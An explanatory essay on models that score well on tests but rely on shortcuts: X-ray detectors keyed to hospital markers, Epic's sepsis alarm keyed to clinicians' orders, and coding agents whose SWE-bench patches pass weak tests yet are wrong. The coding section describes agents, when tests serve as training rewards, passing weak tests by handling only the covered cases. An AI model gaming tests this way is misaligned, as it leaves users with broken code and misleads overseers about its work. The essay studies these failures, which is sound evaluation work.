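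A network trained on X-rays from one hospital could still rely on differences between its departments. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. They also could not identify every difference between the hospitals, since Mount Sinai had sicker patients and its X-rays were labelled more liberally.

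Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported accurate detectors trained on Covid-positive X-rays from one source and Covid-negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors the same way, and these lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The same drop appeared with simpler networks and when the test counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it.

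Heat maps of the regions that most affected the answers highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the Covid source raised the predicted odds of Covid, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, which resembles Vandenburgh's example of a detector that relied on the space above the shoulders. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they changed the suspected cue without changing the lungs.

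DeGrave and colleagues also showed that external validation can miss a shortcut. Both the American and the Spanish data contained differences in how patients were positioned, so a detector could keep using them in the new hospitals. Some of the performance it retained there may therefore have been unrelated to the lungs.

Both teams built their networks for research, and no patient's care depended on them. Newer medical models still rely on shortcuts, though not necessarily the same ones. *RoentMod*, published in 2026, describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and preserves the rest. Radiologists judged the results realistic 93% of the time. Tests with the edited images showed that models trained to detect many diseases, including large general-purpose models, used signs of one disease when judging another. Adding edited images to the training data removed this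 shortcut, but that method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

Scores can also rise at a new site. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a pneumonia model for children had AUCs 5–11% higher on images from the World Health Organization than on held-out images from its own source. The scores rose because human readers agreed about more of the new images, which made the labels more consistent. An external score therefore reflects label quality as well as the model's mechanism.

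### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

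Part of the gap came from how Epic defined the start of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. He adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

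Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024) tested whether the model's success depended on clinicians having already acted. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays and counted only the scores calculated before certain events.

| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
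| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert raised before clinicians acted gave them essentially no information. In about 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

Counting only the scores from before a blood culture reduced the model's AUC to 0.53, while counting only those from before intravenous fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the order would give the model information about their suspicion. The model's inputs also included antibiotics.

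A less troubling explanation for part of the drop is that hospitals have recorded less about a patient early in a stay, so any model has less data to use. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model had fallen by the same amount, it would have scored 0.53 instead of 0.47, so much of its decline may have come from missing data rather than from reliance on clinicians. Either way, the model did not warn clinicians of cases they had not yet suspected.

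The X-ray markers stop being informative when a detector moves to another hospital, but blood culture orders would still be a useful cue at a new site, because doctors everywhere order the test for patients they think have sepsis. The cue would still come too late. Even so, the model could have done well in an external validation that counted every score until discharge. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

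An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that other organizations had published on the sepsis model's benefits for patients in different workflows. A study described by Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

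### The version that held up

Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the analysis was limited to scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original model did worse at every site.

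The new model still takes clinicians' actions as inputs, including medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Checking the timing was therefore more informative than reading the input list.

Each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, so the result does not show that one model works everywhere. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would have performed without this adjustment. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could have missed many patients or raised far more false alarms.

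The model also still produced many false alarms. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Software patches chosen because they pass tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives one of 500 reported problems from open-source projects and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, so the tests here select code rather than a model.

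Engineers faced this problem before language models could write patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of two earlier programs that searched for patches automatically. Among the candidates those programs could generate, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the pool of candidates could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the search was likely to find a wrong patch that passed the tests before it found a correct one. Lucky guessers similarly far outnumbered any real psychics in the psychic company's pool.

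*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured how many accepted patches would fail stricter tests. It used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, and then to write tests that would catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

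One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. The correct patch converts every password to text first, but 25 patches left out this step and still passed. They would fail on a password stored as a number.

Wu and colleagues warn that added tests sometimes reject valid patches that solve a problem differently from how the original developer did. Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests, but relied partly on language models to judge which patches were equivalent. The 20% figure is therefore an estimate of the share of patches that were wrong.

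METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests with human judgement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for their strictness. After the adjustment, the automatic scores still averaged about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rates, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

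Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style. A poorly styled patch can still work, so the gap overstates how often the code was wrong. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, a chance human developers usually get. METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model it tested dates from 2025.

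Acceptance rates in ordinary use look better. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that GitHub projects accepted 83.8% of contributions written with an agent, compared with 91.0% of human ones. But developers choose which contributions to submit and often correct them first. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research showing that most AI-written contributions receive no human review, and that acceptance is a weak indicator of the code's later quality. Rejection does not necessarily mean the code was bad, either. In a sample of 600 rejected contributions, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes only 22% of rejections to the code and 38% to reviewers abandoning the request.

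Replacing a flawed benchmark has not solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because the older one was contaminated. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

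Some of those tasks had tests that rejected correct patches, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones, so the flaws could lower or raise a score. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only sound tasks would have scored at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. A patch that passes a broken task may still be correct, but the pass is weaker evidence that it is.

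Developers also use tests while an agent is working, and often as an outcome reward during training. An agent can then pass a weak test by handling only the cases it covers. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests influenced the choice of a patch and reserving others for the final assessment. An agent can't adjust a patch to fit hidden tests, but those tests can still omit the same cases as the visible ones.

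### Which failures become known

These cases show that models with good test scores can fail on real patients and real code. We can't estimate from these cases what share of deployed models fail, because we only learn about failures that someone has noticed, investigated and published.

Published studies can make failures look more common than they are, because a surprising failure is probably easier to publish than an expected success. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 deployed models fail at new sites, and researchers publish studies of 30% of the failures but only 3% of the successes. Readers would find 30 reports of failure and 27 of success, and might conclude that more than half of such models fail, when the true figure is 10%. Researchers also choose to study systems they expect to have problems. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, chose Covid detectors whose training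 data came close to the worst possible case.

Other failures are never discovered. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them locally. The Michigan study came three years after Epic released its first model, and more than 100 organizations were still using that model in August 2025. Michigan could investigate because it had researchers with access to tens of thousands of patient records. A small hospital that noticed late treatment might be unable to trace it to the model.

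Even a careful study can leave out the worst failures. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the clinicians and the model missed a patient's sepsis, and nobody ever treated it, the study would have counted that patient as not having sepsis and the lack of an alert as correct.
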